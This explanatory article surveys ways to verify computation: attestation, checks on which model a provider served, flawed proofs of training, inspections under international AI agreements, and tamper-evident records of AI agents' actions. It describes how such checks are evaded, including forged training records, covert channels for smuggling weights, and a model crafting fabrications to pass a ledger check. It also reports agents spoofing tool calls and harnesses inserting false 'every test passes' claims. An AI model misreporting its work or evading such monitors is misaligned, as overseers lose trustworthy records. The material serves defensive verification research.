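Many cheap devices, such as sensors, have no protected key. Software-based attestation, which researchers developed for such devices in the early 2000s, relies on timing instead. The verifier sends a nonce, and the device uses it to compute a checksum over its memory in an unpredictable order. A device with altered code can produce the right checksum if it keeps a copy of the original code and redirects the reads to that copy, but each redirection takes extra time, so the verifier accepts only a correct checksum that arrives before a deadline.

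Suppose an honest device needs 2 seconds to compute a checksum and a cheating one needs 2.2 seconds. If network delays vary by 0.3 seconds, the verifier can't reliably distinguish them. Making the computation ten times longer increases the gap to 2 seconds, which is easy to measure. The verifier must also know exactly how fast the device is and prevent it from getting help from a faster computer.

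In 2009, Castelluccia and colleagues defeated such checks on small sensor devices without computing the checksum any faster. Their malicious code removed itself from program memory just before the check and restored itself afterwards. The checksum was correct and on time because the memory it covered was clean at that moment. A verifier can make this attack harder by checking all the device's memory, including the parts that normally hold data.

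### Evidence from physical irregularities

No two chips are identical, even with the same design. A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences, such as how quickly signals travel along two supposedly identical paths. Before the device leaves the factory, the verifier sends it many random challenges and records the responses. Later, the verifier sends one of those challenges again and compares the response with its record. Like a nonce, each challenge can be used only once.

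A PUF identifies the chip but doesn't show what program is running on it. For remote attestation, the chip can regenerate its signing key from its irregularities whenever it needs to sign a measurement, instead of storing the key. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a four-year research programme to build such hardware, in the hope that probing the chip will destroy the irregularities. Such hardware would not by itself have stopped WireTap or TEE.fail, which recovered keys from memory traffic while the processor was using them.

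Despite their name, PUFs can also be imitated in software. In 2010, Rührmair and colleagues trained simple machine learning models on the challenges and responses of a common design, the arbiter PUF. After a few thousand examples, a model could predict about 99% of the responses to new challenges. An attacker with such a model can answer the verifier without having the chip. A PUF that only generates an internal key avoids this attack, because the chip never reveals its responses.

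## Can the owner of the computers prove which model ran or how it was trained?

Attestation is weakest when the prover controls the machine, and companies that run or train large AI models usually control theirs. A verifier that doesn't trust the hardware can check the results instead. This works fairly well for a published model's answers but much less well for training.

### Recomputing a sample of the answers

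Many companies run openly published models for paying customers. A provider can save money by secretly serving a smaller model, or by rounding the promised model's weights from 16 bits to 4. It can also add hidden instructions, for example to advertise a product. The customer sees only the text, and text from a cheaper model often looks just as good.

An auditor with the same weights can check a random sample of the answers by running them through the model. This takes much less time than the original run, because a model generates an answer one token at a time but can process a finished answer in a single pass.

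Comparing two texts would make honest providers look guilty, though. Models normally choose each token at random, according to probabilities they compute, so the same prompt gives different answers. The auditor can remove this variation by using the provider's seed, the starting value of the random number generator. But GPUs also round differently, and a tiny difference occasionally changes a token, after which the two texts diverge.

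*DiFR* (2025) therefore compares the provider's tokens with the predictions of a trusted copy of the model that uses the same seed. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, and chooses "cat" whenever the random number generated from the seed is below 0.6. If that number is 0.31, the token has to be "cat". An auditor whose GPU computes 59.9% instead of 60% also gets "cat". The two machines produce different tokens only if the number falls between 0.599 and 0.6, which happens about once in a thousand tokens. A provider that reports "dog" at 0.31 must have used very different probabilities.

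*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) makes this more precise by treating the computed probabilities as slightly random and estimating how likely an honest machine is to produce the reported token with the given seed. The auditor can then ignore near ties and count only the mismatches that rounding can't plausibly explain.

*DiFR* distinguishes 4-bit weights from the original weights with an AUC above 0.999, using 300 tokens. The AUC is the chance that a random dishonest sample looks more suspicious than a random honest one. It doesn't give the false alarm rate at a particular cutoff, so an auditor who checks millions of answers still has to choose the cutoff carefully. The provider does no extra work because the tokens themselves are the evidence.

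### Fingerprints of activations

An auditor can also compare activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes. An ordinary hash doesn't work for this because a single rounding difference changes it completely. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) found in *TOPLOC* that rounding mostly affects small activations, while large ones come out nearly the same on every machine.

The method records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer, once every 32 tokens. To save space, it treats each value and its position as a point, fits a polynomial through all 128 points, and sends the polynomial's coefficients. This takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 KB for all the last-layer activations of a small Llama model. The auditor runs the finished text through the model and compares the resulting values with the recorded ones.

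Computers store such a number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. Most of the test consists of counting how many of the 128 exponents differ:

| What the provider did | Differing exponents, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Ran the right model on other GPUs or with other software | At most 28 |
| Added hidden instructions to the prompt | At least 67 |
| Ran a different model | At least 125 |

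With a limit of 38, Ong and colleagues detected every change without a false alarm. But they chose that limit after looking at error statistics from the same experiments, so the perfect score is unsurprising, and the method might do worse on unfamiliar hardware. They also report that 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model are hard to tell apart unless the auditor uses the same equipment as the provider. Slight fine-tuning and small changes to the prompt are even harder to detect.

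Ong and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap in the method. A provider can let a small model write the answer and then run the large model over the finished text once. The fingerprints are genuine even though the large model didn't write the text. The provider still saves money, since writing is the slow part. Checking the tokens against the large model's probabilities, as in *DiFR*, should catch this, because the small model's choices won't fit them. *DiFR* also includes activation fingerprints, which detect 4-bit weights from only two tokens but can't show on their own which model chose the words.

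### Random paths through the network

These checks require an auditor with a capable GPU and a copy of the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a check for customers who have neither. Someone first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. For each answer, the provider then commits to the execution trace, the list of all activations. The customer picks a random output neuron and recomputes its value from the neurons that feed into it. The customer then picks one of those neurons at random, recomputes its value the same way, and continues back to the input.

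Checking single neurons at random works less well than checking a path. Related models differ much more in their late layers than in their early ones, and many single-neuron checks would therefore find nothing wrong. A path always passes through the late layers, and it ends at the input, which the customer knows.

For a Llama model with 7 billion weights, the provider needs 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the trace, and the customer needs 12.4 milliseconds to check a path. That is far less than the 388 seconds zkLLM needed for a proof. But the evidence is larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB, and it reveals some of the weights.

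The guarantee is also weaker. The method distinguished the Llama model from its own chat version on all 25 test texts. The researchers then tried to forge traces by searching for activations that fit the real weights, and none of about 3.5 million paths came close to passing. But a forger might need to alter only one neuron. If that neuron is in a layer of 4,096, a random path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of hitting it. Even 1,000 paths, which would take up roughly 3.4 GB, would hit it only about 22% of the time. The researchers leave protection against arbitrary forgeries of language model traces as an open problem. Their method is therefore better suited to catching a provider that swaps models to cut costs than one that wants to falsify a particular answer.

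### Proof-of-learning and how it failed

A developer may claim that it used only licensed data, stayed below a legal limit on computation, or trained the model itself instead of stealing it. The finished weights are poor evidence for any of these claims, so researchers turned to records of the training process.

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights, along with the data and settings used between them. The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the result with the saved copy. Arun and colleagues explain that the verifier repeats the segments with the largest changes in the weights, because honest training should change them in small steps and a forger should have to make a jump somewhere.

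Rounding differences mean that an honest repetition never matches exactly. The verifier therefore accepts a segment if

‖W′ − W‖ ≤ δ,

where W is the recorded checkpoint, W′ is the verifier's own result and δ is the tolerance.

A thief can exploit the tolerance, δ. Suppose δ is 0.5 and the stolen weights are a distance of 100 from a random starting point. The thief records 200 evenly spaced checkpoints on the straight line from that point to the stolen weights and declares a learning rate, or step size, close to zero. When the verifier repeats a segment, the weights barely move, so they end up about 0.5 from the next checkpoint. A few more checkpoints bring every segment within the tolerance, so the record passes even though the thief did no training.

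A verifier can reject an absurd learning rate, but some forgeries are subtler. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues started with invented checkpoints and adjusted the training examples until a real training step led from one checkpoint to the next. This produced valid records with much less computation than the training would have taken. Fang and colleagues found further practical attacks in 2023. Proof-of-learning relied on the false assumption that faking a record takes at least as much computation as producing a real one.

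### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's proof-of-training-data adds a test for memorization. Models temporarily fit data they have just been trained on better than data they haven't reached yet. If a developer claims to have used a book just before checkpoint 50, that checkpoint should predict the book's text unusually well. If it predicts the book no better than material scheduled for later, the developer probably didn't use the book when it said it did.

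This makes it harder to invent a training history afterwards. It is less useful for finding undeclared data because the verifier has to know which text to test. A developer that secretly adds a few hundred documents can still pass every test on the declared ones. Arun and colleagues consider both proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data too insecure for anything but low-value tasks.

### Verde and reproducible training

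Verde, by Arun and colleagues, removes the tolerance altogether. It applies refereed delegation to training, so honest trainers have to get identical weights.

Suppose two trainers disagree after a million steps. Each has saved 20 checkpoints, 50,000 steps apart, and sends the hashes to the referee, who finds the first interval in which the hashes differ. The trainers rerun only that interval and save 20 new checkpoints within it. After about five rounds, they have narrowed the dispute to one training step and repeated less than 6% of the original work.

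The referee then compares hashes for the operations within that step and recomputes only the first operation whose hashes differ. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

Verde's library fixes the order of additions only where it affects the result. The GPU can compute different entries of a matrix product at the same time, in any order, but it has to add the terms within each entry one after another. This leaves some of the GPU's parallel capacity unused, and Arun and colleagues measured how much longer the programs took:

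| Model | GPU | Extra time for inference | Extra time for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

These tests used 32-bit numbers and one GPU at a time. Developers train large models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers on thousands of GPUs, which must also combine their results in a fixed order. Arun and colleagues leave this to future work.

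Verde also needs a second trainer with the same data and program. A client who rents computers can arrange that, but an AI company is unlikely to give a competitor its secret training data just to prove how it trained a model.

### Checks between rival states

A state that agrees to limit its AI development will want to know whether its rivals keep to the agreement. They own their data centers, control the staff and may have hidden facilities. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent layers of verification for activities that use thousands of AI chips for months:

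| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Records that the chip keeps of its own activity | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Physical measurements, such as power use | The analysis poses unsolved problems |
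| Whistleblower programs | Employees who report violations | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Employees' answers to inspectors | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

Each layer is meant to be sufficient on its own once fully developed. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

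### Hashing everything that leaves the building

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, worked out a design for network taps at the boundary of a data center. The verifier receives evidence about all the traffic but can't read any of it:

1. All traffic between the data center and the outside world passes through tapping devices, which hash it and send the verifier only the hashes.
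2. The owner stores the original data.
3. The verifier later picks some hashes, and the owner has to enter the matching data into a secure facility.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the hashes, rerun the declared model on the recorded prompts and check that it produces the recorded answers.

The owner could still train a model secretly, but the taps make it difficult to get the model out, because sending its weights would create traffic that no declared computation explains.

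Random checks of outgoing traffic can limit how much data the owner smuggles out before being caught. Suppose the data center sends 1 GB per second, or 86.4 TB a day, and the facility checks 3,000 random pieces of that traffic each day. If a share p of the traffic is illicit, the owner smuggles out 86.4p TB a day, and the facility finds the first illicit piece after about 1/(3,000p) days. The expected leak before detection is therefore about 29 GB, whatever the value of p. Leaking more slowly doesn't let the owner smuggle out more before being caught, and checking ten times as many pieces reduces the expected leak to about 3 GB.

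The owner could also hide data where a rerun wouldn't find it. Network packets contain fields that are supposed to look random, such as the starting number of a connection. The owner could fill these fields with pieces of a model, or encode a message in the delays between packets. The device in the design therefore overwrites the fields with new random numbers and controls the timing. Both sides contribute to the numbers, and each must commit to its contribution before seeing the other's, so neither can choose the outcome.

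The owner, in turn, worries that the verifier's equipment might send out secrets instead of hashes. A passive optical splitter gives the owner an exact copy of everything that goes to the verifier, so the owner can check this by recomputing the hashes. This is an advantage over attestation because neither side has to trust a chip the other supplied.

Cankaya and colleagues hadn't built the device when they published the design, but they expected that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. The design relies on guards and inspections to prevent radio links and unrecorded cables. It doesn't restrict what people hide in the prompts they send into the data center.

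### Filling the memory

A hidden training run has to store its half-finished model somewhere. In a memory-filling test, the verifier sends a machine a random starting value, and the machine uses it to compute enough data to fill its entire memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and accepts only correct replies that arrive before a deadline. If the machine kept a secret model in part of its memory, it has to recompute the missing data, which makes its reply too late.

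To make recomputation slow, the test derives each value from earlier ones:

L(n) = Hash(n, L(p<sub>1</sub>), …, L(p<sub>k</sub>)),

where p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>k</sub> are other locations. A machine that has discarded one value may have to rebuild thousands of others first.

Amodo Design, an engineering company, tried this on a server with Nvidia H200 chips, as samdorey reports in *Memory Wipes*. The deadline was one millisecond, in which the server's main processor could compute about 40,900 hashes. The engineers arranged the data so that recomputing a missing value would take at least 65,536 hashes. The margin is narrow, since the owner could cheat by connecting a processor 1.6 times as fast.

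Most of the hashes in such a test are intermediate steps that the machine later overwrites. Filling 130 GiB in one piece would have taken 61 hours. The engineers greatly reduced this time by dividing the memory into many small pieces, and they estimate that one compute tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting disks. Disks are much slower. A 1 TB disk advertised at 4,000 MB per second averaged 160 MiB per second and took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill. From this, samdorey estimates that 15 TB of disks could take more than 24 hours.

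The owner has to fill all the memory and disks at the same time, or it could move a secret model from one disk to another during the test. Some memory always stays unfilled because the operating system and drivers need it. The engineers aim to keep this below 1 GiB, but they haven't yet worked out how to fill the memory in network switches.

Memory-filling tests don't show what a machine does between tests, so they work best alongside limits on network traffic. If a rack of servers can send and receive only 10 MB per second, moving 1 TB of training data out before a test takes about 28 hours, and moving it back takes another 28. A state could run the test every day and force a hidden training run to start over each time. This is practical only if the racks contain no disks, because having to fill disks too would make each test take 24 hours and leave no time for legitimate work.

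### Where is the chip?

A verifier may also want to know whether a chip is still in the declared data center or has been smuggled abroad. In one proposed check, a server at a known location sends the chip a nonce, the chip signs it, and the server times the reply. Because signals can't travel faster than light, the chip can be at most 150 km away for every millisecond of the round trip. In glass fiber, where light is about a third slower, the limit is closer to 100 km. Measurements from several servers narrow down the chip's location.

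The check can confirm a declared location, but it can't find a missing chip. A chip can always delay its reply, so a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away. A chip at its declared location may also fail the check if its connection takes a long detour. If someone has extracted the chip's signing key, any computer near the server can answer in its place. Even a confirmed location doesn't show what the chip is computing.

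### The dispute over exact replay

Network taps are useful only if rerunning an honestly reported computation gives the same result. Engineers disagree about how realistic this is for modern AI systems.

The skeptics point out that an exact match depends on all the software, including the mathematical libraries, the communication between GPUs and the code that loads the data. Chip manufacturers own some of this software and don't publish it, and any update can break the match. The extra work also slows down every project, honest or not, which gives everyone a reason to move to unmonitored computers.

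Their opponents reply that most AI software already gives identical results if the setup stays the same. The remaining differences come mainly from the order of additions, so the owner only has to record what determines that order, such as how many requests a GPU handled together. The AI companies DeepSeek and Thinking Machines reportedly use deterministic software in production, and Thinking Machines puts the slowdown at about 5%. That is far below Verde's figures, but Verde matches results across different types of GPU, which is harder.

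The optimists have the better case on inference. Training is harder to check because a verifier can't repeat a step without the model's complete state just before it. For a model with a trillion weights, that state is more than 10 TB. A training step also normally occupies the whole cluster, so an audit facility with 1% as many GPUs would need about 100 times as long for each step. Checking a random sample of steps is possible in principle, but Verde's tests with single GPUs don't show that it would work at this scale.

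As in other spot checks, honest mismatches can hide cheating. Suppose 1% of honest replays fail for technical reasons. Among 3,000 samples, the verifier then expects about 30 failures, give or take about five. If the owner cheats in another 0.1% of cases, that adds three failures, too few for the verifier to notice. The leakage calculation above assumed that a single failure would expose the owner, which holds only if honest failures are extremely rare or the two sides can find the cause of each one.

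### Computers that nobody declared

None of these technical checks covers a data center that the verifier doesn't know about. A state could let inspectors tap every cable in ten declared facilities and train a forbidden model in an undeclared eleventh. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly exclude this problem from their design. Baker and colleagues set a separate goal of showing that no one is hiding AI data centers or large scattered collections of chips.

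For that goal, the layers that rely on people matter most, since an employee or a spy can reveal a building that isn't on any list. Baker and colleagues suggest satellite images as a supplement. A satellite can spot a huge new building with its own power supply, but would have much more trouble finding 10,000 chips spread over a hundred ordinary server rooms.

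## Who should write the record of what an agent did?

A satellite photograph of a data center is good evidence partly because the data center's owner didn't take it. Records of what AI agents did are rarely this independent. The harness, which passes messages between the model and its tools, usually also writes the only account of what happened. Anyone who later checks whether the agent ran the tests has to rely on that account.

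The record of an agent's actions can be wrong if a bug loses entries, the company that runs the harness hides a mistake, or an agent with enough access interferes with it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that staff of two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined roughly 1,300 agent transcripts from one hacking incident and found spoofed tool calls in about 7% of them, all on a small scale.

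### What a sealed log shows

One common protection is a hash chain. The harness hashes each log entry together with the previous hash:

h<sub>i</sub> = Hash(h<sub>i−1</sub>, entry<sub>i</sub>).

Suppose a log has the entries "ran tests, 2 failed", "edited the parser" and "ran tests, 0 failed". If someone later changes the 2 to a 0, h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub> and h<sub>3</sub> all change, so a verifier who already has h<sub>3</sub> will notice the edit.

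A verifier who doesn't already have the latest hash, h<sub>3</sub>, won't notice that the log was changed. Anyone who can edit the log can also recompute the whole chain in milliseconds and hand over a new log with a matching new h<sub>3</sub>. They can also delete the last entry and present h<sub>2</sub> as the final hash. The chain therefore helps only if the latest hash is kept somewhere the editor can't reach, such as with a timestamping service, an idea Haber and Stornetta published in 1991.

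Signing the log stops people who don't have the key from forging entries. Schneier and Kelsey showed in 1999 how to protect old entries even if a hacker later takes over the machine. After each entry, the machine replaces its key with the key's hash and erases the old one, so a hacker who breaks in at noon can't forge the morning's entries.

All these methods protect an entry only after the harness has written it, so the hash chain verified on all 28 false records that Dai and colleagues produced with a harness called aider. In 14 runs, they made aider omit one of the model's replies from the record. In the other 14, they made it add a closing statement that the model never produced, claiming that the agent had re-run the whole test suite and "every test passes".

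### One writer in all sixteen frameworks

Dai and colleagues also searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. They found none. In all sixteen, the harness was the only writer. Only three frameworks kept a log that the harness adds to but never rewrites, and one of these had a checksum, which the harness computed.

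A language model read the code and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no independent record. Humans re-checked only the disputed verdict, on the open-source coding agent aider, and sided with the first model. The audit leaves out Claude Code because its source code isn't public.

A record kept by only one writer can have gaps even when nobody cheats. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends more, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs, GPT-5.5 sent 412 tool calls, and 37 of them, across 19 runs, were missing from the saved records. Each record looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had kept a separate record.

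### Can a careful reader spot a false record?

An auditor without a separate account could still look for signs of tampering in the record itself. Dai and colleagues tested how well this works on records from five harnesses and fourteen small repair tasks. They copied 115 records and made one change to each copy: removing an entry, altering one (for example, turning a failed test into a passed one), or adding one for something that never happened. Three language models and a group of human volunteers then judged the originals and the copies one at a time.

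| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Humans, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 arguably performed best, detecting about half of the alterations. Gemini detected more, but mainly because it flagged so many records overall. Given 1,000 records, ten of them false, Gemini would flag eight or nine of the false ones and more than 400 clean ones.

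Omissions are especially hard to notice. When the researchers asked models directly whether aider's records were faithful, Sonnet called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of the 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek was more likely to flag a faithful record than an incomplete one.

The invented claim that every test passes was easier to catch, because the record contained no test output to support it. Sonnet flagged all 14 of these records when asked whether they were faithful. But when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the claim every time as the agent's own report. An auditor who uses a model to read records should therefore ask it whether anything looks invented.

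With the record, the models could name the fault that the agent had worked on in 74–91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the final code. But they also overestimated how often anything besides the agent's own words supported their answers. For each answer, they quoted the passages they relied on and stated whether it had such support. Compared with a mechanical check of who had written each passage, Sonnet overstated the share of supported answers by 18 percentage points, DeepSeek by 46 and Gemini by 55. A model's own judgement of whether the record supports its answer is therefore unreliable.

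### A ledger outside the harness

A harness has to contact the model and act on the computer, whatever it writes in its own record. Dai and colleagues recorded both kinds of activity with a logging program outside the harness. The program logs every message between the harness and the model, every process that starts and every file that changes, and the harness can't edit this log. In the strictest tests, the harness's only network connection went through the logging program, so it couldn't contact the model unobserved.

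A simple program then compares the two accounts in both directions. If a message is in the ledger but not in the harness's record, the harness left it out, as happened with SWE-agent's lost tool calls. If an entry is in the record but not in the ledger, the harness invented or changed it, as with the claim that every test passes. The comparison exposed all 28 of aider's false records.

The comparison needs some exceptions because harnesses legitimately write a few things that never reach the model. Researchers can therefore easily overstate the method's accuracy by adding exceptions until the false alarms disappear. In one test with 115 clean records, the exceptions the researchers had named in advance left 37 false alarms, and those they added afterwards reduced the number to one.

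They therefore fixed all the rules before the next test, which used 84 new runs of three harnesses with GPT-5.5. The ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations, and the search for invented or changed entries flagged none of the 84 clean records. The search for omissions flagged 15 of them, all from SWE-agent, but those records were incomplete. With only 84 records, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. Later runs with two more harnesses, under the same rules, added 56 clean records without a false alarm, and the ledger exposed 52 of 56 alterations.

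A script made these alterations without trying to fool the comparison, so the rates are not soundness errors. In a harder test, a model that knew the rules and had the ledger tried to get 100 fabrications past the comparison. All 65 attempts with new text failed. The other 35 reused a genuine sentence from the same record, and all passed because that sentence was in the ledger. For example, a forger could copy a true "all tests pass" from before the last edit and paste it in after the edit. The soundness error against a forger who knew this trick was 1.

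The researchers fixed this by letting a ledger entry account for a sentence only once. All 50 attempts in the second round then failed, but the stricter rule also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

A harness can falsify what the model sees as well as the record. The researchers built one that, in 11 runs, changed the output of a failed test to a pass before the model saw it, so the false result entered the ledger too. The process log exposed every case, because a failing test program ends with a different exit code from a passing one. None of the 14 runs without tampering triggered an alarm.

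The last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the message log contains no copy of it, and a harness can change "FAILED" to "PASSED" there without the ledger revealing it. One of the two alterations that the comparison missed in the 84-run test was of this kind. The exit code could have exposed it.

Whoever runs the ledger could also rewrite it. For the 84 runs, Dai and colleagues compared the ledger with the model provider's own stored copies of all 708 model calls and found them identical. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 73% of the calls. The method adds little overhead. It takes about 230 lines of code, apart from the rules for each record format, and the ledger needed 1.1 to 2.8 times as much storage as the records it was used to check.

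### Receipts signed by the runtime

Logging all of an agent's traffic isn't always possible, particularly if someone else runs the agent. Several researchers propose receipts instead. A receipt is a signed record, made by a party other than the agent, of one action the agent took. Its value depends mostly on who holds the signing key.

In the simplest design, the runtime, meaning the part of the harness that carries out tool calls, signs them. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes such a system, called NabaOS. Suppose a user asks an agent to look for emails from Alice, and the search tool finds three. The runtime creates this receipt:

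| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| id | A unique identifier | Lets the agent's answer refer to this tool call |
| tool_name | email_search | Identifies the tool |
| input_hash | Hash of the search request | Fixes what the agent asked for |
| output_hash | Hash of the raw output | Fixes what the tool returned |
| result_count | 3 | Contradicts an answer such as "five emails" or "no emails" |
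| facts | Sender: Alice; subject: "Deadline update" | Allows a comparison of names, dates and prices |
| timestamp_ms | 1708300000000 | Gives the time, here 23:46:40 UTC on 18 February 2024 |
| duration_ms | 150 | Gives the length of the call in milliseconds |
| signature | A message authentication code | Protects the fields that it covers |

The model receives the receipt's identifier and the tool output, but not the key. If its answer refers to a tool call that never happened, the runtime finds no matching receipt. The runtime can also detect a wrong count, such as when the answer mentions five emails but the receipt records a different number.

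The signature in this design covers only the identifier, the tool name, the two hashes and the timestamp. Basu states that it also protects the count, but the formula omits the count, the facts and the duration. Someone who could edit the stored receipts could change the 3 to a 5 without invalidating the signature. A verifier with the raw output could detect the change by checking that output against output_hash and recounting the emails, but a verifier with only the receipt could not. Signing every field would fix this.

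Basu tested NabaOS on 1,200 agent answers with planted errors and 600 without:

| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had found something | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| Source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The check took about 12 milliseconds per answer and wrongly flagged 4% of the correct ones. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but each type had the same number of errors, so the overall rate should equal the average of the six rates, which is 87%. Even 87% would be useful, though many alarms would be false. If 50 of 1,000 answers contained an error, NabaOS would catch about 44 and wrongly flag 38 correct answers. The planted errors may also be easier to find than the ones agents make on their own.

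These receipts protect the user from a model that misreports its tool calls, but not from the company that runs the agent, because the company's runtime holds the key and can sign a receipt for a search that never took place. The receipts also can't serve as proof to an outsider, since the signature is only a message authentication code.

### Receipts signed by the service

The email provider in this example also knows that a search took place, and the agent's operator doesn't control it. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, therefore proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign the receipt. The protocol, Sello, works like this:

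1. The agent presents an access token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The issuer has signed the token, so the operator can't substitute another key.
2. The service carries out the request and writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with the service's own key, and publishes it in a public log that nobody can secretly change.
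4. The owner searches the log for receipts that match the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

An operator who controls the agent and all its local logs still can't forge such a receipt, but someone who steals a service's key can forge receipts and backdate them to before the theft. Sello therefore relies on when a receipt entered the public log, not the date written on it. If the service reports in June that its key was stolen, the owner can reject any receipt that entered the log after the report, even one dated May.

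The cryptography takes little time or storage. On a laptop, Figuera measured about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to check one. An owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. Each receipt takes up 467 bytes, however large the email or file it refers to. The timings don't include sending receipts to a real public log.

The main obstacle is that services have to cooperate, and Figuera acknowledges that none do yet. That might change if laws require logs, or if payment systems pay only services that issue receipts. A related proposal, *TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026), would hold an agent's payment in escrow until the evidence for its work is verified.

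A service can also have its own reasons to lie. An online shop could sign a receipt for a successful purchase even if it never shipped the order. Figuera suggests comparing receipts from several services, since a real purchase should also leave a receipt with the bank.

### Proofs that need no cooperation from the service

An ordinary encrypted web connection doesn't produce evidence that a third party can check. The user's computer and the website share the keys that authenticate their messages, so the user could have invented the website's replies. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with web proofs, which add another party, called a notary.

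The notary and the agent's host computer set up the connection to the website together, which requires no changes to the website. Neither can complete the connection alone, so the host can't fabricate a reply from the website. The notary doesn't see the content. At the end, it signs a commitment to the whole exchange, and the host can reveal selected parts while keeping passwords or private instructions hidden.

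Web proofs take much more time than receipts. Grigor and colleagues measured how long it took to get a reply from five models, with and without a proof:

| Model | Without a proof | First message with a proof | 32nd message with a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |
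| Mistral 8B | 0.9 s | 1.6 s | 6.0 s |

They describe the overhead as typically below three times the normal duration. That is true at the start of a conversation, but by the 32nd message it was higher for four of the five models. The delay grows because the agent resends the whole conversation with every message, so summarising older messages would limit it. At the 32nd message, the extra time was between 4.3 and 5.2 seconds for every model, which hardly matters for an agent that makes one investment decision an hour but would be a nuisance in a chat.

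A proxy server in attested hardware adds at most 18% overhead, but it handles the messages unencrypted and depends on that hardware being secure. In a demonstration trading agent, Grigor and colleagues used such a proxy for the public market prices and used web proofs for the agent's private conversation with the model.

Anyone who obtains the notary's signing key can forge web proofs, although splitting the notary's role among several organisations would make this harder. The host can also present an old proof as new. To prevent this, the verifier can require a nonce in the request to the model.

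| Evidence | Who controls it | Who could forge it | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside ledger | The sandbox's operator | The sandbox's operator | 1.1–2.8 times the record's size in storage |
| Runtime receipt | The agent's operator | The agent's operator | About 12 ms per answer |
| Service receipt | The service | The service | 0.45 ms and 467 bytes per action |
| Web proof | The notary | Anyone with the notary's key | 0.6–1.1 s for the first message, 4.3–5.2 s for the 32nd |

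A company that runs its own agents and worries only about the model's mistakes can use runtime receipts. A customer who doesn't trust the company running the agent needs evidence from a service or a notary.

### What receipts miss

Receipts cover only actions that go through a service that issues them. If an agent reads emails through a service that signs receipts and then copies them to one that doesn't, the owner sees a record only of the reading. An agent that acts without contacting any service leaves the same empty log as one that did nothing. Confining the agent to channels that are recorded helps with this in a way that better signatures don't. The ledger that Dai and colleagues kept could show omissions because the harness had no other route to the model.

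Genuine receipts can also mislead if someone selects which ones to show. A host that wants its trading agent to buy a certain stock can ask the model 20 times and present only a reply that recommends buying, along with its valid proof. If the model recommends buying 10% of the time, the host has an 88% chance of getting at least one such reply. A public log reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Figuera points out that a log's operator could return only ten of an owner's twenty receipts, and all ten would pass every check. If services numbered the receipts for each token, a missing number 7 would reveal a gap, but the owner still wouldn't notice if the last few receipts were missing.

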